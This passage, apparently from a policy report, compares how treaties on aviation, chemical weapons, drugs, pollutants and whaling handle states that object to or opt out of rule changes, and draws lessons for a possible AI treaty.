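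The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban a single airline or every airline that a particular country certifies. In April 2022 it added 21 Russian airlines, because Russia had allowed them to fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates. An airline on the list loses access to the whole EU market.

None of these measures depends mainly on filed differences. They respond to weak supervision, which a government is unlikely to report voluntarily.

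### How many states file

A widely repeated finding is that over 70 percent of states had no effective system for identifying and notifying their differences. This figure probably dates from ICAO's audits of 2013 to 2015. ICAO's *USOAP CMA Report* for 2016–2018 put the share at more than 50 percent and called this a 20 percent improvement on the previous three years. The earlier share was therefore a little over 70 percent if the improvement was 20 percentage points, or closer to 63 percent if it was a relative fall of 20 percent.

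The share has fallen since, as ICAO's *USOAP CMA Report* for 2019–2021 and the later audits show:

| Audit period | States without an effective system for identifying and notifying differences | States with difficulty publishing significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | Probably about 70% | Not known |
| 2016–2018 | More than 50% | More than 80% |
| 2019–2021 | More than 45% | More than 80% |
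| 2022–2024 | About 40% | 80% |

ICAO gives slightly inconsistent figures for the most recent period. According to its audit report, over 60 percent of audited states have an effective system, so fewer than 40 percent lack one. Its paper for the 2025 Assembly reports deficiencies in more than 40 percent.

The right-hand column has hardly changed, and it may matter more for safety, because a difference filed only with ICAO doesn't help a pilot who never hears about it. Each state must therefore also publish its significant differences in its national aeronautical information publication, the manual that airlines and pilots consult before flying there. American controllers, for instance, give air pressure in inches of mercury, while the international standard uses hectopascals, and a crew needs to know this to set its altimeter correctly.

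Most failures to file seem to come from a lack of capacity. ICAO's 2013 paper found that most states that didn't meet their obligations had no working procedure for meeting them. A state has to compare each standard, often after translating it, with national law and with what airlines and airports do. The annexes change frequently, and newer standards tend to specify a result rather than a method, which makes it harder to tell whether a country complies. Just over half of the audited states had no formal training programme for the staff involved. In some countries, the government also gives aviation a much lower priority than health, education and poverty.

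ICAO's slow publication of differences added to the problem. Article 38 requires the Council to notify other states of differences immediately, but ICAO was publishing them in printed supplements. In some cases these came out 8 to 45 months after the amendment had begun to apply, with an average delay of 22 months. The paper suggests that states may have stopped reporting promptly because the information was of so little use by the time it appeared. ICAO has since moved to an online system, which 43 percent of states had used in the latest audit period.

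### What silence means

An aviation standard binds a state that stays silent, just as a shipping amendment does. But ICAO also needs notices of difference to find out what rules each country actually applies, because a state that files nothing may not be following the standard.

A state that has not filed a difference may comply fully, may never have checked, or may know that it falls short and prefer not to say so. Forty percent of ICAO's members, roughly 77 governments, lack an effective system and can't reliably tell which of these applies to them, so nobody else can infer much from their silence. This is presumably why ICAO, in its note, asks states to declare explicitly that they intend to comply.

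As a result, the number of filed differences is a misleading measure of uniformity. A country with a large, careful aviation authority may report hundreds of small differences, while one with an understaffed authority may report none. Better reporting would raise the number of filed differences even if countries' rules were becoming more alike. The 2013 paper recorded a significant increase in filings while ICAO was encouraging states to report.

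A state that departs from an international standard complies with Article 38 only if it files a difference. But states often have practical reasons not to file. Filing takes skilled staff and can prompt other countries to refuse recognition, whereas a breach of Article 38 carries no automatic penalty. ICAO's paper proposed wider access to information about differences, together with safeguards against its misuse.

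### The differences filed against CORSIA

Most filed differences are too technical to attract attention outside the industry. An exception is the dispute over CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation. The scheme requires airlines to offset growth in the industry's emissions above a baseline by buying credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere. The Council adopted CORSIA as part of Annex 16 in June 2018, and airlines had to start monitoring their emissions in January 2019.

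EU governments were among those that filed differences. In November 2018 they agreed to notify ICAO that European law departed from the new CORSIA standards. The EU already had its own emissions trading system, in which airlines need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit on flights within Europe. That system covers all emissions on these routes, while CORSIA covers only their growth, and the governments didn't want to accept CORSIA in a way that might oblige them to give up their own scheme.

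Other governments thought CORSIA's requirements were too strict. China, India and Russia did not volunteer when offsetting began in 2021, and developing countries had long argued that richer ones should bear more of the cost of cutting emissions. The scheme's designers dealt with reluctant states by applying the offsetting requirement route by route. Through 2026, while participation is voluntary, airlines need to offset emissions on a route only if the countries at both ends take part. If either stays out, no airline has to buy credits for that route, so the participating country's airlines don't lose business to competitors.

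The EU's departure shows that a stricter rule can cause as much trouble as a weaker one. Supporters of CORSIA wanted a single worldwide scheme to replace a patchwork of national charges, so they saw the standard as a maximum as well as a minimum. Article 38 lets a state keep its own rules, but it doesn't settle whether that state may charge a foreign airline under them. The EU had tried to cover flights to and from other continents in 2012 but retreated after protests from China, the United States and others. ICAO acknowledges this kind of conflict in its note, which says that stricter rules matter most where they affect other states' aircraft.

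Article 33's recognition rule gives states little leverage to enforce CORSIA, because it concerns airworthiness certificates and crew licences, and an aircraft's airworthiness does not depend on whether its operator has bought carbon credits. Governments could still use their control over airspace to put pressure on foreign airlines, but the Convention sets no specific penalty for ignoring CORSIA.

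From 2027, offsetting is due to become compulsory for all countries except the poorest and those with little air traffic. Large countries that stayed out of the voluntary phase will then have to comply, file a difference or break the rule. Their choice will test Article 38 more than anything in the scheme so far.

Article 38's opt-out may not explain why ICAO's members adopted a carbon scheme, CORSIA, in 2018 while IMO's members still hadn't adopted one by December 2026. CORSIA charges only for growth in emissions, began with volunteers and had American support when governments agreed on its outline in 2016. The shipping framework would charge for much more, and the United States threatened its supporters. Either CORSIA's weaker demands or its American support could be enough to explain the different outcomes.

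### Does free departure produce uniformity?

Almost every country belongs to ICAO. An airliner can fly between nearly any two of them, and its crew will find broadly the same rules, signals and documents at both ends. No government had to accept a standard against its will. Defenders of filed differences can argue that states agree to demanding standards because they know they can depart from them, and then mostly choose not to.

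The audit results suggest that aviation is less uniform than it looks to a passenger. Besides the problems with filing, ICAO reports that a third of its members struggle to promptly align their laws and regulations with the annexes. The uniformity that does exist may come more from the need to fly abroad than from the procedure.

One way to separate these explanations is to compare different areas of aviation. States can file differences in all of them, but they face losing recognition only in some. The scores are world averages for the end of 2024:

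| Area | Average audit score | Can other states penalise a shortfall by refusing recognition? |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness of aircraft | 82.5% | Yes, of airworthiness certificates |
| Crew licensing and training | 74.5% | Yes, of licences |
| Aircraft operations | 71.9% | Yes, of airlines' operating certificates |
| Air navigation services | 66.4% | No |
| Airports | 66.4% | No |
| Accident investigation | 56.1% | No |

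The three areas with the highest scores are those in which other countries can refuse recognition, and the American ratings cover the same three. Because the filing procedure is the same in every area, the higher scores must have another cause, and pressure from abroad is a possible one.

This evidence is only suggestive. ICAO began auditing the top three areas in 1999 and the bottom three in 2005, so states have had longer to improve in the top three. An independent accident investigator is expensive for a small country that may need one once in a decade. The scores also measure how well governments supervise aviation, which is not quite the same as whether their rules match the standards. And air navigation services, where recognition plays no part, improved by 9.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2024, more than any other area in the table.

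Still, the procedure probably does little on its own to produce uniformity. Manufacturers sell the same aircraft worldwide and build them to satisfy the largest markets, which would make aircraft similar even without ICAO. An airline that wants to fly to New York or Frankfurt needs a home regulator that American and European authorities trust. This pressure, like port inspection of ships, works only on activities that have to cross borders.

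Article 38 probably helps in another way, by letting the Council adopt new standards without waiting for the slowest or most reluctant member, and by letting a government with a good reason to differ do so openly. Governments allowed no departures where they thought even a few would be too dangerous, as over the high seas.

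## How chemical weapons, drug, pollution and whaling treaties change what they control

Many treaties list the chemicals, drugs or animals they control, and the parties keep the treaty current by adding to the list or changing its limits. In four such treaties, one party's refusal to accept a change has very different effects. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a refusal sends the change to all the parties for a decision. Under a 1971 drug treaty, it releases the refusing party from some controls but not others. Some parties to a pollution treaty can stay outside a new listing by doing nothing, and a member of the whaling commission can exempt itself entirely from a change by objecting in time.

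### Chemical weapons: an objection sends the change to all parties

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since April 1997 and has 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Three lists, called schedules, name chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons.

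The main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention is hard to change. According to *Article XV Amendments*, a third of the parties must first ask for a special conference. An amendment then needs yes votes from a majority of all parties (97 of 193), and a single no vote defeats it. Once every party that voted yes has ratified the amendment, it binds all parties, including those that abstained or did not attend.

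Changes to the schedules follow an easier path:

1. A party sends its proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 parties, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. All parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation becomes the decision.
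4. If even one party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, where every party has a vote, decides at its next session. The Conference tries for consensus and can otherwise decide by two-thirds of those present and voting.
5. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference sets another period. Nobody has to ratify it, and nobody can opt out.

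A single objection can therefore delay a change but can't defeat it. If all 193 parties voted at the Conference, 129 could adopt the change and 65 could block it. The silence rule also covers rejections, so one party can bring a proposal before the Conference by objecting to its rejection.

The easier procedure covers the whole chemicals annex, but elsewhere it covers only matters "of an administrative or technical nature". The drafters entirely excluded the rules on challenge inspections, in which one party can demand that inspectors visit a site in another at short notice. Governments accepted a quick way to change which chemicals inspectors look for, but not how inspectors could enter a site against the government's wishes.

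### How Novichok agents joined Schedule 1

Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to list them, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new kind of weapon. The agents were therefore not on Schedule 1 when the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993.

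On 4 March 2018, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. That summer a woman in nearby Amesbury died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same kind of nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the chemical's identity. It was not on any of the schedules.

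Diplomats soon began to discuss a change. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, records that Guatemala raised the possibility on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later Russia suggested that the Director-General draft one. But only a party can start the procedure, and none did so until October. Two rival proposals then followed almost the same course:

| Step | Proposal by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands | Proposal by Russia |
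|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Executive Council | Recommended adoption, 14 January 2019 | Did not recommend adoption, 25 February 2019 |
| Objection to the Council's result | By Russia, April 2019 | By Burundi, April 2019 |
| Revision | None | One of five groups of chemicals dropped, September 2019 |
| Conference | Adopted, 27 November 2019 | Adopted, 27 November 2019 |
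| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The joint proposal covered two large families of Novichoks, including the one the Salisbury agent reportedly belonged to. Russia's proposal had five parts. Two were narrower versions of the same families, and the third was a single Novichok that the joint proposal did not cover. The fourth was a group of carbamates, unrelated nerve agents that the United States researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth was another group of suspected Novichoks, which the OPCW's staff judged not to meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

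In January, Russia dissociated itself from the Council's consensus on the joint proposal without blocking it. It objected only in April, shortly before the 90 days ran out. Its foreign ministry called the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" (Sanders-Zakre, 2019, *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*) and suggested that the parties consider both proposals as a package. The British ambassador called the objection a cynical attempt to undermine the OPCW.

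On 30 April, Russia proposed talks with the three sponsors to merge the two texts. Costanzi and Koblentz report that the sponsors refused to merge them and wanted the Conference to decide on each proposal separately. Russia saw that its fifth group would not win enough support and dropped it in September. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the decision on Russia's text, notes that the revised version took account of the Director-General's evaluation and the Council's consideration of the original proposals.

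The Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. No delegation asked to speak, and CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) describes spontaneous applause. The Director-General notified the parties on 10 December 2019, so the changes entered into force for all of them on 7 June 2020, as OPCW (2019) had calculated.

If nobody had objected, the joint proposal could have taken effect in mid-October 2019, about a year after its submission. The objection delayed the change by about eight months, but the final list was longer. It included carbamates that only Russia had proposed, and Russia had accepted the two large families it had tried to narrow.

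Russia probably compromised partly because it expected to lose a vote. In June 2018 the parties had voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. At the November 2019 session, when Russia and China criticised the draft budget, the United States called for a roll-call vote. A minority was more likely to be outvoted at the OPCW than under the Montreal Protocol, whose parties had apparently never voted on anything.

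The Novichok change is the closest precedent from the field of security for a limit on AI. It involved weapons, hostile great powers and an accusation of attempted murder, yet it bound every party without ratification. At least one draft AI treaty contains a similar procedure. But governments gave up fairly little by agreeing to the change, because the OPCW's scientific advisers had reportedly found no peaceful use for Novichoks, so no industry stood to lose a product.

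The change also banned nothing new. Under the convention's general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, whether or not a schedule names it, so the Salisbury attack was already illegal. Listing the agents added duties to declare and inspect facilities that work with them, but these duties have gaps. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes need not declare it. Governments also need not declare sites they have already dismantled. In April 2018, Russia announced the demolition of the institute at Shikhany where former Soviet scientists say the agents were developed.

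Chemists can also work around a list. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz warned that the new entries left out one of the known Novichok families and most relatives of the single agent Russia had added. In August, two months after the change took effect, a nerve agent poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Kelle reports that it combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself listed. He concludes that lists are an inherently limited way to carry out a general ban.

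An AI treaty that listed dangerous capabilities would have the same weakness as Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, since developers could build an equally dangerous system that matched no entry. A general ban on catastrophic systems could cover what the list missed, if governments could agree on which systems it covered. The convention's general ban on chemical weapons applied throughout the 23 years that the parties left Schedule 1 unchanged, including the more than two years between the Salisbury attack and the first update.

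### Drugs: an opt-out with a minimum

Three United Nations treaties control drugs, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs decides what goes on their lists. The UN's Economic and Social Council elects the Commission's 53 member states. Under the oldest of the three treaties, the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a simple majority of members voting can change its lists, and parties can't opt out. In December 2020 the Commission voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to take cannabis off that convention's strictest list.

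The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances covers drugs such as LSD, amphetamines and tranquillisers. It entered into force in August 1976. The United Nations' depositary record, *Convention on Psychotropic Substances*, lists 184 parties. The treaty text, in the Centre for International Law's *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971), describes how the parties add a drug to one of its four schedules.

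The process starts when a party or the World Health Organization (WHO) sends information about a drug to the UN Secretary-General. The WHO then assesses how harmful the drug is and how useful it is in medicine. Its findings are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the Commission may also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors. Listing a drug takes the votes of two-thirds of the Commission's members, or 36 of 53, which is equal to about a fifth of the number of parties.

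The decision takes full effect for each party 180 days after the Secretary-General announces it. A party that disagrees can ask the Economic and Social Council to review the listing, and the Council may confirm, alter or reverse it. The decision stays in force during the review. If the initial information suggests that a drug belongs in one of the two strictest schedules, the parties must consider controlling it provisionally before the Commission decides.

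A party can also make a partial opt-out. Within the 180 days, it may notify the Secretary-General that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls, and it must give its reasons. But it must still apply a minimum, which depends on the schedule:

| Schedule to which the drug is added | Licences to make and sell it | Prescriptions | Rules on international trade | Statistical reports |
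|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (strictest) | Yes | Yes | Imports and exports | Yes |
| II | Yes | Yes | Imports and exports | Yes |
| III | Yes | Yes | Exports only | No |
| IV | Yes | No | No | No |

In all four cases, the party must also respect other countries' bans on importing the drug and punish people who break the rules that remain. If the Commission moves a drug from one schedule to a stricter one, the party must still meet at least all the requirements of the old schedule.

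For example, in March 2015 the Commission added mephedrone, a stimulant sold in Britain and elsewhere as a legal substitute for ecstasy, to Schedule II. A party that gave notice would still have had to license manufacturers, require prescriptions, control imports and exports, and report statistics to the international drug board. It could have avoided the duties to limit the drug to medical and scientific use, make companies keep records, put warnings on packages and inspect factories. These exemptions are significant, but they mostly affect the party's own territory. The remaining duties protect other countries, which would otherwise receive uncontrolled exports.

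At the same session, however, the Commission postponed a decision on China's proposal for international controls on ketamine, an anaesthetic that people also take recreationally. The WHO had advised against the controls because hospitals in poor countries depend on the drug.

Governments seem to have rarely, if ever, filed partial opt-outs. This may mean that most found the full controls acceptable, or that the minimum controls covered so much that opting out gained them little. There is therefore little evidence of how the convention's partial opt-out works in practice, but the design could still be useful for AI. A state that rejected a lower ceiling on training compute might remain bound to license large data centres, report big training runs and control exports of advanced chips, so other governments would at least know what it was building.

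A minimum of this kind works only if the remaining controls are useful on their own. Licences and trade rules reduce the harm from a drug even in a country that lets factories skip some record-keeping. Reporting a training run gives other governments time to respond, but it does not make the resulting system less dangerous.

### Persistent pollutants: silence can mean yes or no

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, adopted in 2001, restricts chemicals that last for years in the environment, build up in animals and travel long distances. It initially covered 12 chemicals, including the pesticide DDT. It has 186 parties, not including the United States, which signed but never ratified it.

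Adding a chemical usually takes several years. A party proposes it, and a committee of 31 experts checks whether the chemical meets the treaty's criteria. The committee then writes a risk profile and assesses possible controls. If it recommends a listing, the conference of the parties decides by consensus or, if consensus fails, by a three-quarters majority. The listing takes effect one year after the depositary notifies the parties.

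The Stockholm Convention's default rule for opting out resembles tacit acceptance in shipping treaties. A new listing binds a party unless it says within a year that it can't accept it. However, when a government joins the convention, it may declare that no new listing will bind it until it ratifies that listing. Australia, India and China all made this declaration, so the countries using this option include some of the world's largest chemical producers. Costa Rica made a similar declaration when it joined several shipping treaties, but it was an exception there.

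The declaration changes what happens when a government does nothing. If two governments both ignore a new listing, the one that made no declaration is bound after a year, while the one that made it stays free indefinitely. Neither has to object formally or explain itself.

The survey described earlier counted 20 added substances, of which Australia had accepted none, India eight and China 11. The parties added three more chemicals in 2023 and three in 2025, including the insecticide chlorpyrifos, so the list is now about three times its original length. In 2023, China accepted five more substances, which had been listed in 2015 and 2017, bringing its total to 16.

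China's record suggests that delay is more common than refusal. Controls on the nine substances added in May 2009 took effect for most parties in August 2010, but for China only in March 2014. Controls on three added in 2015 took effect for most parties in December 2016, but for China only in June 2023. A limit that was appropriate when adopted could be badly out of date after a six-year delay, particularly if the technology was changing quickly.

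The number of listings a country has ratified can also understate how much it restricts at home. In July 2025, Australia used its own chemicals law to ban the import, manufacture and use of three groups of fluorinated chemicals on the Stockholm list, with limited exceptions. A government may be willing to restrict a substance but slow to accept an international obligation to do so. Other countries then have less assurance, since Australia's parliament could relax a national rule without consulting them.

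Parties that need more time can instead register for specific exemptions, which let them continue certain uses of a chemical, normally for five years. This seems better than a permanent opt-out because the exemption names the use and expires unless the parties extend it. But a government that makes the declaration doesn't have to apply for an exemption.

The convention puts some pressure on holdouts through trade. A party that has not accepted the listing of a chemical counts as a non-party for exports of that chemical. Suppliers in other countries can send it the chemical only for certain purposes, and only if the importing government certifies each year how it will use the chemical and limit releases. These restrictions have little effect on a country that makes the chemical itself.

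### Whaling: full freedom for objectors

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling puts its limits in a schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend under Article V if three-quarters of the members voting agree. Amendments must be based on scientific findings, and the Commission can't divide a quota among countries.

An amendment takes effect 90 days after the Commission notifies the governments, unless one of them objects. A first objection delays the amendment for every government by another 90 days, during which other governments can also object. A late objection can extend this period further. The amendment then binds every government that has not objected.

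A whaling country might accept a quota if its competitors did, but not if they could go on hunting. The extra period under Article V lets it see who has objected before it commits itself. The disadvantage is that each country that objects gives its competitors a reason to do the same.

In July 1982 the Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast and passed by 25 to 7, with five abstentions. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. The moratorium became binding on all other members in February 1983, before any of its zero limits applied.

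The objectors included the two largest whaling countries, but most of the objectors stopped commercial whaling within a few years anyway. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. The Soviet Union kept its own but ended commercial whaling in 1987. Japan came under pressure from the United States, because under US law a country that undermined the Commission could lose its fishing rights in American waters. In 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw its objection in return for a promise that the United States would not impose that penalty, and the withdrawal took effect in stages from 1987. Worldwide commercial catches fell from more than ten thousand whales a year around 1980 to very few by 1990.

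The right to object therefore did not prevent the moratorium from working at first. American fishing law probably did more to stop Japan's commercial hunt than the vote did, because under Article V Japan could have carried on legally. The later history was less favourable:

- Norway had stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season but kept its objection. It resumed in 1993 and now catches several hundred minke whales in most years, under quotas that it sets itself.
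- Japan used Article VIII, which lets a government issue its own permits to kill whales for research. It took more than a thousand whales in some years. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research under that article.
- Iceland did not object in 1982. It left the convention in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation, a statement that it would not be bound by the moratorium. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

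Under many treaties, a party that misses its chance to object can do as Iceland did and leave, then rejoin on better terms if the other members accept them. Bolivia, for example, left the 1961 drug convention and then rejoined in 2013 with a reservation for the traditional chewing of coca leaves.

The voting rule also made the moratorium hard to end. The 1982 decision committed the Commission to a review by 1990 and to considering other catch limits. But replacing the zero limits takes another three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the members voting can keep them indefinitely. In September 2018, Japan asked the Commission to allow some commercial hunting and lost by 41 votes to 27. It then announced it would leave, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019.

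Norway kept its opt-out and is still a member, while Japan gave up its opt-out and eventually left. This suggests that an opt-out can keep a dissatisfied country inside a treaty, where other members can at least ask it for data and argue with it. But two countries are weak evidence, and Japan, which had a large distant-water fleet and more serious disputes with other members, might have left even if it had kept its opt-out.

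An AI ceiling described as temporary could become permanent in the same way if relaxing it required a large majority. Some governments would welcome that, but others would foresee it and refuse to agree to the ceiling. The treaty could instead let the ceiling lapse unless governments voted to renew it by a fixed date, though a deadlock would then end the ceiling.

### Counting the pairs that an opt-out leaves behind

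The survey's count of pairs gives a rough measure of how far opt-outs divide a treaty. Among six parties, one opt-out leaves five of the 15 pairs under the old rule, and two leave nine: eight between an objector and a party that accepted, and one between the two objectors. In general, if *k* of *n* parties opt out, the number of pairs under the old rule is:

*k*(*n* − *k*) + *k*(*k* − 1)/2

The 37 governments that voted or abstained on the whaling moratorium formed 666 pairs. Of these, 138 pairs, or 21 percent, included at least one of the four objectors and so stayed under the old limits. Counting pairs overstates the moratorium's reach at the time, because those four countries took most of the world's commercial catch and were still legally exempt.

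The gap is wider for the Stockholm Convention because it has so many parties. If only Australia, India and China had stayed outside a listing, the old rule would still have applied to about 3 percent of the pairs among 186 parties, but these countries have roughly a third of the world's people. One country can matter even more for a particular chemical. In 2017 the parties listed short-chain chlorinated paraffins, which factories use in metalworking and plastics. China, the largest producer of chlorinated paraffins, was not bound until 2023, but its absence affected only about 1 percent of the pairs.

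The count also treats a party that opts out as wholly exempt from the new rule. Under the 1971 drug convention, a party that gave notice of an opt-out would still share licensing and trade rules with all the others, so each pair it forms with another party would be partly under the new rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves no pairs under the old rule, because the 2019 changes bound all parties, including Russia and its critics.

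## Why powerful states resist consenting in advance

The 2020 additions to the chemical weapons schedules bound the United States, Russia and China without ratification, because all three had accepted that possibility when they joined the treaty. So powerful states sometimes consent in advance to rules they haven't seen, but only rarely, and they usually keep some special protection.

### The objection and the reply

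Before a government ratifies an ordinary treaty, its legislature can read the text, estimate the burden and refuse. Under a rule that lets a majority bind everyone, the legislature approves only a procedure for setting obligations later. Officials from other countries help set them, and the citizens bound by the obligations can't vote those officials out.

A parliament that lets a ministry set pollution limits can overrule the ministry or take the power back, but it can't overrule a majority of foreign governments. If it comes to regret a treaty limit, its diplomats need a new majority to loosen it, as the whaling countries found. Binding votes can also strengthen a government against its own parliament, because ministers can agree abroad to something that parliament would have rejected. The countries that outvote a state may have little at stake themselves. If only five of a treaty's 150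 parties had companies building frontier AI systems, the other 145 could vote for a very low ceiling without closing any projects of their own.

Defenders of binding votes are right that, under treaty law, a state that ratifies the procedure has consented to its results, and that this consent is limited because the procedure covers only certain subjects and a state can leave. It is less clear that these two limits protect a state as well as a veto would.

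A treaty that limits which subjects the parties can adjust can still leave the size of the adjustments open. A legislature that approved the Montreal Protocol in 1988 knew which chemicals the parties could restrict by adjustment, but not that they would replace the 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out two years later. Parties with the power to lower a ceiling on training compute could in theory lower it to zero. If the treaty instead let them cut the ceiling by no more than half every two years, a legislature could work out the lowest possible ceiling before ratifying. After six years, for example, it would be an eighth of the original level.

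The right to leave a treaty protects a state only if the state can leave before the new obligation applies and can bear the consequences. A country with a large market or a leading AI industry could bear them more easily than most. Its departure would also do more damage to the treaty, which gives the other parties a reason not to adopt limits it strongly opposes. The right to leave therefore protects powerful states best. It would also be a serious weakness in an AI treaty, because a limit achieves little once a leading developer's home country has left.

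Neither limit makes foreign officials answerable to the voters whose rules they help to write. But without a treaty, people can also suffer from decisions they had no say in, as when a company in one country builds a system that causes a catastrophe in another. The sovereignty objection is strongest for hazards that stay inside one country. When a hazard crosses borders, a state that refuses a common limit protects its own self-government partly at the expense of other people's. Leaving each state free to decide is therefore not neutral, though this doesn't show that a two-thirds vote is a fair way to set the limit.

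### What the major powers have joined

Bélanger and Morin, whose survey of environmental treaties supplied the four families of procedure, also compared the procedures in the treaties that individual countries had joined. Treaties that included the United States or Russia were more likely than others to have a hard veto, which requires every party's consent to any change. They were less likely to have a hard majority procedure, which binds outvoted parties to a change unless they leave the treaty. Germany and Japan also leaned towards the hard veto, while Denmark, France and the United Kingdom fell in between. China's record was closer to those of Senegal, Peru and Mexico, leaning towards soft majority procedures, under which a majority can adopt a change but each state can opt out of it.

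The researchers also measured inequality among each treaty's parties as the richest party's share of the group's combined GDP minus the share it would have if all the parties had equal GDPs. For example, if the richest of five parties has 60 percent of the combined GDP, the score is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. Hard veto procedures had the highest median score of the four families, at 0.20. A quarter of the hard veto cases scored above 0.51, while the equivalent threshold in the other families was at most 0.30.

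Bélanger and Morin suggest that a powerful state does well in ordinary bargaining and so has more to lose from a rule that lets others decide. They offer this as a hypothesis for later research, and their figures can't establish it. Treaty size is a rival explanation, since hard veto treaties have a median of eight parties and a small group can manage with unanimity. Bélanger and Morin explain China's record partly by size. China had signed 90 of the agreements, against an average of 174 for the countries they compared, and it mostly joined large ones, with an average of 102 parties against 67. If they are right, size may also explain some of the American and Russian records.

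China's record is also weak evidence that it would accept binding votes on AI. A state loses little when it is outvoted under a soft majority procedure, because it can decline the result, as China did for years with some of the chemicals newly listed under the Stockholm Convention.

### Why the ozone adjustments are missing from the count

Of the survey's 30 hard majority procedures, 16 could bind a state without its consent, but most of these deal with small matters or come with conditions. Under the International Plant Protection Convention, for example, an amendment accepted by two-thirds of the parties binds the rest only if it creates no new obligations. Three treaties have stronger clauses, and Bélanger and Morin wrote that nobody had ever amended them. One has since been amended, the convention of the International Hydrographic Organization, which coordinates the charting of the seas.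 Its amendments entered into force in November 2016, but they reorganised the institution rather than restricting what its members may do.

The Montreal Protocol's adjustments look like a much bigger exception. Bélanger and Morin don't mention adjustments when they discuss the consequential clauses, and their coding of individual treaties is in an online dataset. Two details suggest that they left adjustments out. They searched for provisions on "amendments", a word the Protocol reserves for a different procedure, and they note that another team found more treaties by also counting "modifications" and "revisions". Their table of combinations also has only four procedures in which a majority vote alone binds everyone, and all four apply only to annexes. Adjustments can change limits in the Protocol's main articles, so they don't seem to belong with those four.

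The survey probably omits adjustments because of how it defines an amendment, since the treaty database that Bélanger and Morin used does list them. One entry, the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, quotes the clause that makes adjustments "binding on all Parties".

Adding one procedure to the 16 would not change the finding that states rarely accept binding votes. However, the United States was among the Protocol's original supporters and joined it despite its general preference for vetoes.

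### An American court and the methyl bromide exemptions

A state can accept binding votes internationally and still have trouble applying the results at home. The best-known American case is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into the soil before planting. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could exempt "critical" uses of it from the 2005 phase-out. In February 2003 the United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes for 16 uses. The parties deadlocked over the exemptions that November, but at an extraordinary meeting in March 2004, they approved 8,942 tonnes for the United States. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could be newly made or imported, and the remaining 1,283 had to come from existing stocks. Under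 the parties' conditions, a country was supposed to allow new supplies only if its stocks were insufficient and it had taken every feasible step to reduce its use.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued a rule that allowed the full 7,659 tonnes. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that EPA had broken the conditions by not subtracting the existing stocks, which appeared to be at least as large as the whole exemption. It also objected that EPA had let other users draw on those stocks and had not checked whether a smaller exemption would be enough. NRDC's expert expected the new supplies to cause more than ten deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer. EPA replied that it had kept to the agreed amounts and that the other conditions were only recommendations.

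The court ruled for EPA. It held that the parties' decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. That act lets EPA grant exemptions only to the extent "consistent with the Montreal Protocol", but the judges reasoned that details the parties agreed on later were not part of the Protocol. The exemption clause was an "agreement to agree", which courts do not usually enforce even in a contract.

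The judges also had a constitutional worry. If the decisions were law, then either Congress had given lawmaking power to an international body, or it had let the parties amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. They imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, whose members later agreed at a meeting to a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Nobody, they wrote, would say that the meeting had changed American law. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international law blog, noted that most of the early commentary had focused on this constitutional argument. But the judges did not rule on whether binding decisions would be unconstitutional, because they chose a reading of the statute that avoided the question.

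The judges thought the other parties could enforce the decisions through negotiation, and did not say that the United States could ignore those governments. They also noted that the other parties had not started the Protocol's procedure for breaches. That may have been tact, since governments often prefer not to accuse a major contributor, so it is weak evidence of what they believed the decisions required.

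### What the court left open about adjustments

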